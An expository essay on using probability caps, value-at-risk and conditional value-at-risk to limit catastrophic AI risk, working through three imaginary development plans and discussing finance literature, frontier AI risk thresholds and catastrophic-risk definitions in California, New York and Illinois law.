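# Probability caps and conditional value-at-risk as limits on catastrophic AI risk

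## Limits on the probability of disaster, and the example used throughout

A probability cap sets the largest acceptable chance of a disaster. For example, a government might forbid companies from going ahead with any AI project that has more than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Statisticians call this a chance constraint, and a bank's limit on "value-at-risk" uses the same idea. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), also from finance, is the average loss over the worst part of the range of outcomes, such as the worst 1%. Either measure could be used to limit catastrophic risk from AI. CVaR depends on how bad a disaster would be as well as how likely it is, whereas a probability cap limits only the likelihood.

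A cap on the probability of disaster rules out any plan that exceeds it, however large the plan's benefits. A plan with a 1.1% chance of disaster fails a 1% cap even if it would also cure every known disease. Weighing expected harm against benefits is different, because a large enough benefit can justify an extra chance of disaster. This method multiplies each possible harm by its probability, adds up the results and compares the total with the benefits.

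### Where the rule comes from

The economist A. D. Roy proposed a "safety-first" rule for investors in 1952. The investor names a level of wealth that would count as a disaster and picks the portfolio with the smallest probability of ending below it. *Roy's Safety‐First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events* (Chiu, Wong and Li, 2012) adds the conditions that the investor has a fixed budget and that expected final wealth must be at least the disaster level. Roy's rule minimizes the probability of disaster instead of capping it, however much expected return the investor gives up.

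Telser (1955), in *Safety First and Hedging*, turned the problem round. Telser's investor fixes an acceptable probability of disaster first and then takes the highest expected return available within it. If W is final wealth, s the level needed for survival and p the cap, the rule is:

maximise E(W) subject to Pr(W < s) ≤ p

Operations researchers arrived at the same form while working on a heating oil problem. *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* (Charnes, Cooper and Symonds, 1958) studied how to schedule heating oil production when demand depends on the weather. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues later recalled in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* (1972) that their first model for the client, Standard Oil of New Jersey, treated nature as an opponent in a game, which credited the weather with "clairvoyant malevolence". The company's policy was to supply all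 demand, but in some weather demand would exceed what it could supply, as had already happened several times. So the team looked for a way to write the policy as a rule that holds "almost all, but not all, the time".

Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, made a general method of it. A chance constraint has the form

Pr(g(x, b) ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − p

Here x is the decision, b stands for everything uncertain (the weather, say), and g ≥ 0 is the condition that ought to hold, such as supply being at least as large as demand. Two details matter for AI. First, with several conditions, one can set p for each of them or for all of them jointly. The joint version is stricter, because if ten conditions each fail 1% of the time, there may be a failure up to 10% of the time. Second, the constraint limits only the probability of the circumstances in which the condition fails, which Charnes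 and colleagues call the rejection region. A winter that leaves customers one barrel short counts as much against the limit as an equally likely winter that leaves them a million barrels short.

Atwood, Watts and Helmers (1985), in *Safety-First Models Based on Sample Statistics*, worked out what such a rule costs in a small agricultural case. A firm chooses a mix of six activities using ten past observations of their earnings. With no cap, the best mix has an expected income of $161,088. Its income would have fallen below $90,000 in two of the ten observations, though never below $84,721. A 10% cap on the chance of falling below $90,000 leads to a mix with an expected income of $159,621, which would not have fallen short in any of the ten observations. The firm gives up $1,467 of expected income to avoid a one-in-five chance of falling short by at most about $5,300. That is a poor trade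 unless falling below $90,000 has some further consequence, such as leaving the firm unable to repay its bank.

### The case against a fixed cap, and for it

Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, compared Telser's kind of rule with expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, and found two conflicts. The first arises because no gain can justify exceeding the cap. If a portfolio sits exactly at the cap, and the investor clearly prefers it to another that also meets the cap, any further chance of ruin, however tiny, forces the investor to switch. This violates expected-utility theory's continuity axiom, under which a small enough extra chance of something bad cannot reverse a clear preference, so no utility function can reproduce the choices of someone who follows a fixed cap.

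Arzac's second objection comes with numbers. Imagine an investor who cares about expected wealth and the probability of ruin, and about nothing else. Three portfolios are worth considering:

| Probability of ruin | Expected wealth |
|---|---|
| 35% | 0.89 |
| 55% | 0.97 |
| 75% | 1.12 |

Under a cap of 60%, the investor takes the middle portfolio. But choosing between the other two by coin toss gives the same 55% chance of ruin and a higher expected wealth, 1.005. So whatever weight the investor gives to ruin, at least one of those two is better than the middle one, and no consistent weighing of ruin against expected wealth could justify choosing the middle portfolio.

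I would not call either objection fatal.

Arzac grants that users of the method can compare expected wealth under looser and tighter caps before choosing one, which reintroduces some weighing of risk against wealth. Users may also want a rule that refuses to trade one for the other. *Continuation-Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure* (2026) places Roy's rule in a long line of theories that put avoiding ruin ahead of expected return, and classes that priority as an assumption about preferences. Someone who holds that preference about extinction will not be persuaded to drop it by a proof that it violates continuity.

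### Caps proposed for AI

Safety regulators have used probability caps for decades. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites two. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". Each figure needs its unit of exposure, because a shorter period includes less of the total risk.

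In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) asked how far this practice could apply to the most capable AI systems. They define a risk threshold as a limit on estimated risk, stated as both the likelihood and the severity of harm. One of their examples limits how many percentage points a system may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

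Their best argument for such thresholds, to my mind, is about timing.

A company that has already built a system has strong reasons to judge its risk acceptable whatever the estimate, and a threshold fixed in advance makes that judgment harder to justify. Measuring risks in a common unit also lets a company compare biological risks with cyber risks and allocate its safety effort consistently. Koessler and colleagues weigh these benefits against the poor quality of the estimates. There have been few AI incidents, so the estimates come mostly from modelling and expert judgment, and a company that must stay under a cap has a motive to produce low estimates. They conclude that, for now, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them.

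Other proposals directly concern extinction or loss of control. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has suggested in public talks that a tolerable probability of extinction from AI would be about one in a hundred million per year. In 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark and three co-authors proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that humans lose control of very advanced AI. It is named after Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the American atomic bomb project. According to the writer Pearl Buck, Compton would have stopped the work if the calculated chance of the bomb destroying the Earth had exceeded about three in a million. Compton's figure was a probability cap, while the Compton constant is an estimate to which a cap could be applied.

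Ziosi and colleagues describe how caps could also enter practice through safety cases, which are structured arguments backed by evidence. Some researchers want developers to use them to show that the probability of a system causing a catastrophe stays below an acceptable level for as long as the system is in use.

### What laboratories use instead

Most AI companies state their limits as capability thresholds rather than probabilities. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model requires extra safety measures. For instance, a company might require stronger security once a model can give useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, which they could define by capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors. In April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues found that developers still usually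 used capability thresholds to decide what risk to accept.

Capability thresholds are attractive because a company can test a model's abilities far more reliably than it can estimate the probability of a catastrophe. But the risk also depends on who has access to the model, what they want and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues would therefore derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A company would first choose an acceptable level of risk, then trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and finally look for the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit. The capability threshold would thus be based on a probability cap, even though nobody would consult the cap when releasing a model.

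Practice in 2026 was looser than that. According to Ziosi and colleagues, some developers stop development or release when a model crosses a threshold, while others set a series of thresholds, each with its own safety and security standards. Many leave out the safety margins called for in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers also tend to judge each risk separately and often have no explicit method for adding the risks up. As in the heating-oil example of separate and joint constraints, a model could narrowly pass every test and still carry a total risk that nobody would have accepted.

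### Three imaginary plans

A worked example lets us compare the rules numerically. The loss, L, measures how bad an outcome is: 0 for no catastrophe, 5 for a catastrophe from which civilisation recovers, and 100 for human extinction. These scores are assumptions, and people could reasonably argue for others. Three imaginary plans for developing AI have the following probabilities over their whole course.

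| Plan | No catastrophe (L = 0) | Recoverable catastrophe (L = 5) | Extinction (L = 100) | Any catastrophe | Expected loss | 1% cap on any catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.145 | passes |
| B | 99% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 1% | 0.905 | passes |
| C | 95.95% | 4% | 0.05% | 4.05% | 0.25 | fails |

A plan's possible losses and their probabilities make up its distribution. The expected loss is the average of the losses, weighted by their probabilities. For Plan A it is 0.009 × 5 + 0.001 × 100 = 0.145.

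The tail is the bad end of the distribution. In Plan A, the worst 1% of the distribution consists of the 0.9% chance of a recoverable catastrophe and the 0.1% chance of extinction. The 99% quantile, which financiers call the value-at-risk, is the smallest loss for which the chance of losing that much or less is at least 99%. It is 0 in Plans A and B, because each has a 99% chance of no catastrophe, and 5 in Plan C.

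The example uses a 1% cap to keep the arithmetic easy; Russell's figure is about a million times smaller. Plans A and B both have exactly a 1% probability of disaster, so both pass, although extinction is nine times as likely under B. A developer following Telser's rule would take the most beneficial plan that passes, and so would choose B over A if B offered any additional benefit. Roy's rule gives no reason to prefer A either, because the two plans have the same probability of disaster.

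Plan C fails the cap by a wide margin, yet it has the lowest chance of extinction of the three. Someone who cared only about extinction would rank C first, then A, then B. The order by expected loss is A, C, B, though a higher score for extinction could put C ahead of A. A rule that improves on the cap has to distinguish A from B. It also has to evaluate C, which, compared with Plan A, halves the chance of extinction but makes a recoverable catastrophe more than four times as likely.

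## Value-at-risk, and what a probability cap leaves out

A bank's limit on value-at-risk and a government's cap on the probability of an AI catastrophe are the same rule written in two ways. The bank chooses a probability and limits the loss that goes with it, while the government chooses a loss and limits its probability. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, writes the value-at-risk (VaR) at a tail level α, such as the 99% used earlier, as:

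VaR_α(L) = min{x : P(L ≤ x) ≥ α}

Two lines prove that capping P(L > x) at 1 − α is the same as limiting the VaR to x:

1. The probabilities of L > x and L ≤ x add up to 1, so P(L > x) ≤ 1 − α means exactly that P(L ≤ x) ≥ α.
2. P(L ≤ x) never falls as x rises, so it is at least α for every x from the VaR upwards and for no smaller x. Hence P(L ≤ x) ≥ α means exactly that VaR_α(L) ≤ x.

The 1% cap on any catastrophe therefore requires the VaR at the 99% level to be 0. The three imaginary plans score as follows.

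| Plan | P(L ≤ 0) | P(L ≤ 5) | VaR at 99% | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 99.9% | 0 | 0.1% |
| B | 99% | 99.1% | 0 | 0.9% |
| C | 95.95% | 99.95% | 5 | 0.05% |

VaR thus ranks A and B equal despite their different chances of extinction, and it ranks C worst. It can also jump when a probability rises only slightly. A plan with a 1% chance of extinction and no other danger has a VaR of 0, but if that chance rises to 1.01%, its VaR becomes 100.

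### Severity beyond the threshold

The usual complaint against VaR has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A limit on risk should respond to how bad the outcomes are.
2. VaR does not change when the losses beyond it grow.
3. So VaR is a poor limit on risk.

Rockafellar criticizes chance constraints in general for ignoring how bad a failure would be. If a constraint holds with 99% probability, failure in the other 1% of cases could mean "merely inconvenience or a disaster". He also points out technical faults, including that the VaR of two activities together can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs.

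VaR doesn't change when the losses beyond it grow. If every loss above the VaR gets worse, by any amount, the probabilities of the losses up to the VaR stay the same, and so does the smallest loss whose cumulative probability reaches 99%. Plan A's VaR would still be 0 if every recoverable catastrophe in it became an extinction, or if extinction scored a million instead of 100.

It is less clear whether a limit has to respond to severity, because a regulator can set the threshold at extinction itself. If nothing is worse than extinction, a cap on its probability leaves out no worse losses. Stuart Russell suggested a cap of this kind. In the worked example, a 0.5% cap on extinction rules out Plan B and allows A and C, so a probability cap distinguishes A from B when the capped event is extinction. In terms of VaR, the tail level is now 99.5% and the limit is 5. The VaR at that level is 5 for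 A and C, and 100 for B.

This reply works for someone who cares only about extinction, but not for a regulator who also wants to limit lesser catastrophes. A plan with no chance of extinction passes any cap on extinction, even if it has a 30% chance of causing a recoverable catastrophe or will probably leave humanity permanently disempowered, alive but without control of its future. The regulator could lower the threshold to include disempowerment, but the cap would then again treat unequal outcomes alike. The regulator could instead add separate caps for lesser harms, but would then have to choose several numbers.

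The reply also fails if some outcomes are worse than extinction, such as a permanent regime of mass suffering. A cap on "extinction or worse" would then still have the original defect, because a developer could replace part of a plan's extinction risk with a risk of something worse without changing the capped probability.

Another possible defence of VaR is that the limit might safely ignore the severity of losses if the people choosing under it take severity into account themselves. Telser's investor, for example, maximises expected wealth, which depends on the size of every loss, and uses the cap only as a backstop. On this view, the cap only has to limit how often disaster strikes, because the investor's own caution limits how bad it is.

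### How a VaR limit changes choices

Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, examined that division of labour and found that it fails. Their investor is risk-averse, so large losses already count heavily in the decision before any limit is imposed. The investor maximises the expected utility of wealth at a future date, in a complete market, where the investor can buy protection against each possible state of the world separately. A VaR limit then requires the probability that wealth ends below a given floor to be at most t.

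The best plan under this limit divides the states into three groups. In good states, the investor ends up much like an unconstrained investor who started with slightly less money. In middle states, insurance holds wealth at the floor. In the worst states, which have a total probability of exactly t, the investor buys no extra protection. The investor's tastes and starting wealth don't affect which states fall in this last group.

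A one-dollar shortfall uses up as much of the allowance t as losing everything. The investor therefore saves the allowance for the states where protection costs most. Those are the worst states, because money is scarce in a crash, so a promise to deliver it then costs more.

The effect appears in an invented example where an investor has $100 and faces one good state and two rare ones. A cap limits the probability of ending below $80 to 1%. The investor has logarithmic utility, a standard model of moderate risk aversion, so without the cap they would spend a share of wealth equal to each state's probability on payoffs in that state.

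| State | Probability | Price today of $1 in that state | Wealth with no limit | Wealth under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 98% | $0.94 | $104.26 | $103.62 |
| Bad | 1% | $0.02 | $50.00 | $80.00 |
| Terrible | 1% | $0.04 | $25.00 | $24.85 |

With no limit, wealth would fall below $80 in both rare states, which together have a 2% chance. Raising wealth to $80 costs an extra $0.60 in the bad state and $2.20 in the terrible one. The limit allows one of the two to stay below $80, so the investor insures the bad state, which is cheaper. The money comes from the other two states, which leaves the terrible state slightly worse than it would be with no limit.

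A proof in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) shows why a rule based on VaR invites this. An agent can achieve the best possible VaR at the 99% level by choosing a set of states with a total probability of at least 99%, then taking the action whose worst result within that set is best. Nothing outside the set affects the action, so the rule in effect lets the agent choose up to 1% of futures to disregard.

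Basak and Shapiro prove that, under standard assumptions about utility and prices, expected losses in the worst states are at least as large with the VaR limit as without it. They also compare VaR with an alternative that limits the expected shortfall below the floor, valued at market prices. In their calculations, losses in the worst states under the VaR limit are often two to ten times as large as under the alternative.

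That ratio overstates the harm done by the VaR limit. In the same calculations, losses in the worst states are only 1% to 10% larger under the VaR limit than with no limit. Most of the gap between the VaR limit and the alternative comes from the protection that the alternative adds. A fairer criticism is that the VaR limit offers no protection in the worst states and makes losses there slightly larger by drawing money elsewhere.

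### A developer under the same incentives

Suppose an AI developer has a draft plan with a 0.9% chance of a recoverable catastrophe and a 0.9% chance of extinction. The total is 1.8%, so the developer must cut 0.8 percentage points to meet a 1% cap. Plan A cuts them from the risk of extinction, and Plan B cuts them from the risk of a recoverable catastrophe. Both plans meet the cap, and the developer has a reason to choose the cheaper one.

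Plan B may well be cheaper. Developers can fairly directly reduce the chance that criminals use a model for a large cyberattack by screening requests, watching accounts and closing those that look suspicious. Keeping a system more capable than its overseers under control is harder, and nobody knows what a solution would cost. If the developer's safety budget is fixed, money spent on getting under the cap may come out of work on control, which would make extinction more likely than with no cap.

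The analogy is imperfect because the worst states in Basak and Shapiro's market are by definition the most expensive to insure against, while the worst AI outcomes may not be the most expensive to prevent. If a cheap precaution greatly reduced the chance of extinction, a developer under a cap would take it first, and the cap would happen to reduce extinction risk.

Developers may also care less about severity than Basak and Shapiro's investor does. A company can lose no more than it owns, whether an accident kills a thousand people or a billion. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (Armstrong, Brigo and Tse, 2020) describes earlier work on traders in this position, who share in the profits and can walk away from extreme losses. Neither a VaR limit on the final result nor a limit on the average loss in the tail restrains such a trader at all. The trader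 can arrange to earn a small amount almost always and lose an enormous amount with a tiny probability, adjusting both to satisfy either limit.

This is a warning against relying on conditional value-at-risk alone, but it only partly applies here. To get round a limit on the tail average, the trader needs losses that can grow without bound as their probability shrinks, and a scale that stops at 100 for extinction doesn't allow them. Armstrong (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, also found a kind of limit that can restrain these traders. The risk manager scores the results with an ordinary risk-averse utility function, in which each further loss counts for more than the last, and sets a limit on that score.

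### Checking the limit continuously

In *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits* (2008), Cuoco, He and Isaenko objected to Basak and Shapiro's assumption that banks check VaR only once, at the end. If the risk manager recalculates VaR throughout, a trader under a VaR limit always takes less risk than one without a limit, and extreme losses become less likely. A limit on the average loss in the tail can then be converted into an equivalent VaR limit.

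Armstrong and colleagues' version of the model shows why. Over a short period with fixed holdings, the trader's losses follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The curve's average and spread determine its whole tail, and both depend on how much the trader has invested. A strict enough VaR limit therefore caps the investment, and a smaller investment makes every loss smaller, including the worst. This protection disappears if the trader can buy derivatives, contracts that pay out only in chosen circumstances. Armstrong and colleagues argue that such a trader can keep renewing a risky bet that satisfies a tail-average limit at every moment.

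A regulator could likewise ask an AI developer to re-estimate the probability of catastrophe every month or with every new model. Frequent checks would help if the developer could reduce the danger as easily as a trader sells shares. Sometimes it could, by pausing a training run or withdrawing a service, but it could not recall a model whose weights people had already downloaded. AI also has no single quantity, like the amount invested, that makes mild and extreme losses grow and shrink together. Precautions against cyberattacks may leave the risk of extinction unchanged, as in Plan B, and re-estimating the total probability more often would not reveal that.

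### Thresholds in American state law

Lawmakers have drawn the same kind of line. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines "catastrophic risk" by a threshold of harm. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to either of two results:

- death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
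- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

The harm must arise from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a human did it.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The text published by the New York State Senate repeats California's two figures and three kinds of incident, and adds that a fall in share value does not count as property damage. Illinois passed a law in 2026 with a nearly identical definition, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts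 Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The threshold of 50 people is arbitrary. An earlier version of the California bill set it at more than 100, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Any threshold puts all the harms above it in one category, so these laws count both an incident that seriously injures 51 people and the extinction of humanity as catastrophes. Permanent disempowerment might not count if it happened gradually and without deaths or property damage.

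These laws, though, set no numerical cap on the probability of a "foreseeable and material" risk. The definition determines which risks a large developer must assess and describe publicly. A single low threshold of harm is sensible for that purpose because it covers moderate disasters as well as extreme ones. Both states also let developers use several tiers of thresholds, but these are optional and are for judging a model's capabilities. New York comes closest to grading the harm itself, since its new AI office is to consider an incident's severity when deciding whether to pass a report to other parts of government.

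The single class would matter much more if a legislature added a numerical limit to the existing definition, such as a 1% cap on the chance of a catastrophe. Incidents that injure a few dozen people are presumably far likelier than extinction, so they would make up nearly all of the estimated probability. A developer could then meet the limit by preventing these smaller incidents, while a tenfold rise in the chance of extinction might be too small to noticeably change the total.

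## Conditional value-at-risk and the axioms behind it

At tail level α, CVaR is the average loss in the worst t = 1 − α of a plan's distribution, so it rises whenever any of those losses gets worse. VaR is the smallest of those losses. Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori (2001), in *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management*, called VaR a "best of worst cases scenario" and asked why anyone who had picked out the worst cases would look only at the least bad one. They proposed averaging the worst cases instead and called the result "expected shortfall", a name bank rules also use.

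For each of the three imaginary plans, CVaR at the 99% level is the average loss in the worst 100 of 10,000 equally likely futures.

| Plan | Worst 100 futures | Total loss | CVaR at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 extinctions, 90 recoverable catastrophes | 1,000 + 450 = 1,450 | 14.5 |
| B | 90 extinctions, 10 recoverable catastrophes | 9,000 + 50 = 9,050 | 90.5 |
| C | 5 extinctions, 95 recoverable catastrophes | 500 + 475 = 975 | 9.75 |

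CVaR distinguishes A from B, which VaR could not do. It also ranks C first, whereas expected loss ranks A first and the 1% cap rules out C.

Plan C does well on CVaR because only 95 of the 400 recoverable catastrophes in its 10,000 futures fall in the worst 100. The other 305 don't affect its CVaR, which would still be 9.75 if the 400 became 4,000. Compared with A, C avoids 5 extinctions but adds 310 recoverable catastrophes, or 62 for each extinction avoided. On the assumed scale, extinction is only 20 times as bad as a recoverable catastrophe. Someone who accepts that scale and still chooses C must have some further reason to care more about the tail than about the rest of the distribution.

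### Outcomes that straddle the boundary

Many writers describe CVaR as the expected loss given that the loss exceeds VaR. That is correct if losses vary smoothly, as Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) assumed in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, the paper that made the measure popular. It fails when a single outcome has a sizeable probability, as extinction does. The description can then be read as including or excluding losses exactly equal to VaR, and neither reading defines CVaR correctly.

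| Plan | VaR at 99% | Average loss above VaR | Average loss at or above VaR | CVaR at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 14.5 | 0.145 | 14.5 |
| B | 0 | 90.5 | 0.905 | 90.5 |
| C | 5 | 100 | 6.17 | 9.75 |

Averaging only the losses above VaR gives C the worst possible score, although C has the lowest chance of extinction. This average can also rise when a plan becomes safer. If Plan A's developer cut the chance of a recoverable catastrophe from 0.9% to 0.1% and changed nothing else, the average loss above VaR would rise from 14.5 to 52.5, because extinction would make up a larger share of the remaining risk. CVaR would fall from 14.5 to 10.5.

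Including losses equal to VaR dilutes the tail instead. Plan A's VaR is 0, so the average includes all the futures where nothing goes wrong. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) gives the general case, a bond that loses N with a probability p smaller than the tail mass t. The diluted average is Np, while the true average over the worst t is Np/t. With a 0.6% chance of extinction and a 1% tail, the diluted average is 0.6% of N and the true average is 60% of N.

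The remedy is to count only as much of the boundary outcome's probability as is needed to fill the tail. Rockafellar describes this as splitting an atom of probability. In Plan C, extinction fills 0.05 percentage points of the 1% tail, so the remaining 0.95 points come from the 4 points of recoverable catastrophe. The abstract of a Fields Institute talk, *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk*, describes the result as a weighted average of VaR and the average loss above it. For Plan C, this is 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 100 = 9.75.

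Acerbi and Tasche avoid the word "conditional" for this reason. No condition on the size of the loss picks out 95 of Plan C's 400 recoverable catastrophes, since all 400 have the same loss. They prefer a definition that averages VaR over every level from α to 1:

CVaR_α(L) = (1/(1 − α)) ∫ VaR_β(L) dβ, for β from α to 1

Plan C's VaR is 5 from the 99% level to the 99.95% level and 100 above that, which again averages to 9.75. Because CVaR is an average of VaR over these levels, a slight change in α never makes it jump. Acerbi and Tasche also prove that the average of the worst 1% of a random sample approaches CVaR as the sample grows, so the picture of sorted futures is accurate.

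### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

Both definitions require finding VaR first, which is awkward for anyone searching among many plans, because VaR can jump as the plan changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev found a way round this:

CVaR_α(L) = min over x of { x + E[(L − x)⁺] / (1 − α) }

Here (L − x)⁺ is the amount by which the loss exceeds x, or zero if it does not. The calculation for Plan A at the 99% level follows.

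| x | Expected excess over x | Excess divided by 0.01 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.145 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| 3 | 0.115 | 11.5 | 14.5 |
| 5 | 0.095 | 9.5 | 14.5 |
| 10 | 0.090 | 9.0 | 19.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The CVaR is the smallest total, 14.5. Raising x by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and subtracts P(L > x)/(1 − α) times that amount from the second. So the total falls while the chance of a loss above x is greater than 1%, and rises once that chance is less than 1%. In Plan A the chance is exactly 1% for every x from 0 up to 5, so the total is flat there. The lowest x that gives the minimum is the VaR, so the same calculation gives both measures.

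The formula lets an investor minimise over the portfolio and x together, without calculating VaR separately. If the loss in each possible future is a convex function of the portfolio, the whole problem is convex, so a portfolio that no small change can improve is the best possible. With a finite list of futures and losses that are linear in the portfolio, the problem becomes a linear program, which computers can solve quickly even when it is very large.

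Rockafellar and Uryasev tested the method on a mix of large American stocks, small ones and government bonds, assuming normally distributed returns. They could check the answers because, with such returns and a binding target for expected return, minimising CVaR, VaR or variance gives the same portfolio. The choice of measure matters for AI because catastrophic losses are far from normally distributed.

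Extinction also violates the convexity condition. In a given future, extra spending on safety either prevents extinction or does not, so the loss drops from 100 to 0 in a single step. The formula is still useful because, when only three losses are possible, the minimum always occurs with x at one of them. A developer dividing up a safety budget could fix x at 0, 5 and 100 in turn, find the best division for each, and keep the best of the three. Each search is easy if spending on every precaution has diminishing returns.

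### Why a CVaR limit is stricter than the matching cap

A plan that satisfies a CVaR limit of x at level α also satisfies a cap of 1 − α on the probability of a loss above x. The proof is short:

1. VaR is the smallest loss in the worst 1 − α of the distribution, and an average is never below the smallest thing averaged, so VaR_α(L) ≤ CVaR_α(L).
2. If CVaR_α(L) ≤ x, then VaR_α(L) ≤ x.
3. VaR_α(L) ≤ x means exactly that P(L > x) ≤ 1 − α, as the previous section proved.

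The reverse does not hold. Plan A meets the 1% cap on any loss above 0, but its CVaR is 14.5. Since no loss in the example is below 0, a CVaR limit of 0 would rule out every plan with any chance of catastrophe.

A regulator would have to choose a higher limit, which changes the comparison with the original cap. A CVaR limit of 10 at the 99% level ensures that the chance of a loss above 10 is at most 1%, but it sets no such bound on the chance of a loss above 0. C therefore passes despite its 4.05% chance of catastrophe, while A and B fail. The limit also caps the chance of extinction at 0.1%, because a 0.1% chance of losing 100 is enough to bring the average over the worst 1% up to 10.

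In *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006) were interested in this strictness for computational reasons. Checking a chance constraint may require simulation, which takes too much computation when the permitted probability is small, and the set of decisions that satisfy the constraint may not be convex. One alternative is to draw random futures and require the condition to hold in all of them. With 200 decision variables and a 1% cap, a standard bound requires 285,063 futures for 99% confidence that the resulting decision meets the cap.

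Nemirovski and Shapiro look instead for a convex constraint that guarantees the original one. A chance constraint in effect scores each failure as 1 and each success as 0, and limits the average score. They replace this score with a convex function that is never lower, so any decision with a low enough average on the new function also meets the cap. Every function they allow lies on or above some ramp, which is flat at zero and then rises in a straight line through 1 at the point of failure. A ramp therefore gives the tightest approximation, and the resulting constraint is exactly a limit on CVaR. They credit Rockafellar and Uryasev with the idea of using CVaR this way.

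In this account, the probability cap is the real aim and CVaR is a cautious substitute. For someone who cares only about the probability of crossing a threshold, a CVaR limit rules out some acceptable plans.

### The four axioms

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four properties that they thought any measure of risk should have, and called a measure with all four "coherent". With ρ for the measure and X and Y for the losses from two plans, the properties are:

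| Axiom | Statement | Meaning for catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If X ≤ Y in every future, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y) | A plan that does no more harm in any future never scores worse |
| Translation invariance | ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c | A certain extra harm of 5 raises the score by 5 |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(kX) = kρ(X) for k > 0 | Doubling the harm in every future doubles the score |
| Subadditivity | ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y) | Two projects together never score more than the sum of their separate scores |

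Engineers and investors often measure risk by adding a safety margin of a few standard deviations to the expected loss. Rockafellar points out that this measure violates monotonicity, which requires that a plan never score as riskier than one that does at least as much harm in every outcome. If extinction counts as a loss of 100 and the margin is three standard deviations, a plan certain to cause extinction scores 100. A plan with an even chance of extinction or no harm scores 200, because its expected loss and standard deviation are both 50.

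Translation invariance comes from banking. Föllmer and Weber (2015) explain in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* that ρ is the money a bank must add to a position to make it acceptable, so adding a million euros in cash reduces the requirement by a million. Nobody can hold a reserve against extinction, so here the axiom means only that ρ has the same units as the loss, and a plan certain to cause a recoverable catastrophe therefore scores 5.

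CVaR satisfies all four axioms, while VaR satisfies all but subadditivity. CVaR is subadditive because, in the worst 1% of futures for two projects combined, the average loss from either project cannot exceed that project's average over its own worst 1%. The combined average therefore cannot exceed the sum of those two averages. Rau-Bredow (2019), in *Bigger Is Not Always Safer*, objects to the subadditivity axiom itself because bank mergers can create extra risk. Two AI projects might likewise do more harm together than the sum of what each would do alone. Subadditivity does not cover that case because it applies only when the combined loss equals the sum of the separate losses.

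Coherence is a weaker reason to choose a risk measure than it sounds. Expected loss is coherent, and so is the worst possible loss, which is 100 for all three plans and so doesn't even separate A from B. Rockafellar notes that a measure that considers only one chosen future is also coherent, though "hardly to be recommended". The axioms rule out VaR, but they cannot settle whether A or C is better, because expected loss and CVaR both satisfy them and rank the two plans differently.

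### Doubling a loss when extinction cannot be doubled

Positive homogeneity fits catastrophe least well. No loss can exceed extinction, which scores 100, so doubling every loss in Plan A has no meaning. The axiom still makes sense as a change of units. If a regulator scored extinction at 200 and a recoverable catastrophe at 10, every CVaR would double and the plans would rank in the same order.

Trouble starts when doubling means twice as much actual harm. A pandemic that kills four billion people may be much more than twice as bad as one that kills two billion, if the survivors of the larger one cannot rebuild. Föllmer and Schied (2002), in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*, raised the same difficulty about finance. A position a hundred times larger can be more than a hundred times as risky, because its owner may be unable to sell it. Föllmer and Schied therefore dropped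 positive homogeneity and subadditivity and put a weaker axiom, convexity, in their place:

ρ(λX + (1 − λ)Y) ≤ λρ(X) + (1 − λ)ρ(Y), for λ between 0 and 1

A blend of two positions must not score worse than the weighted average of their scores, but larger positions may score disproportionately worse. Rockafellar gives the example k log E[exp(L/k)], where k is a positive number that sets how steeply the measure penalises large losses. With k = 10, Plan A scores 31.4. If every loss doubled, it would score 130.9, more than four times as much. A measure that more than doubles when losses double cannot be subadditive, because doubling a plan's losses is the same as adding them to themselves.

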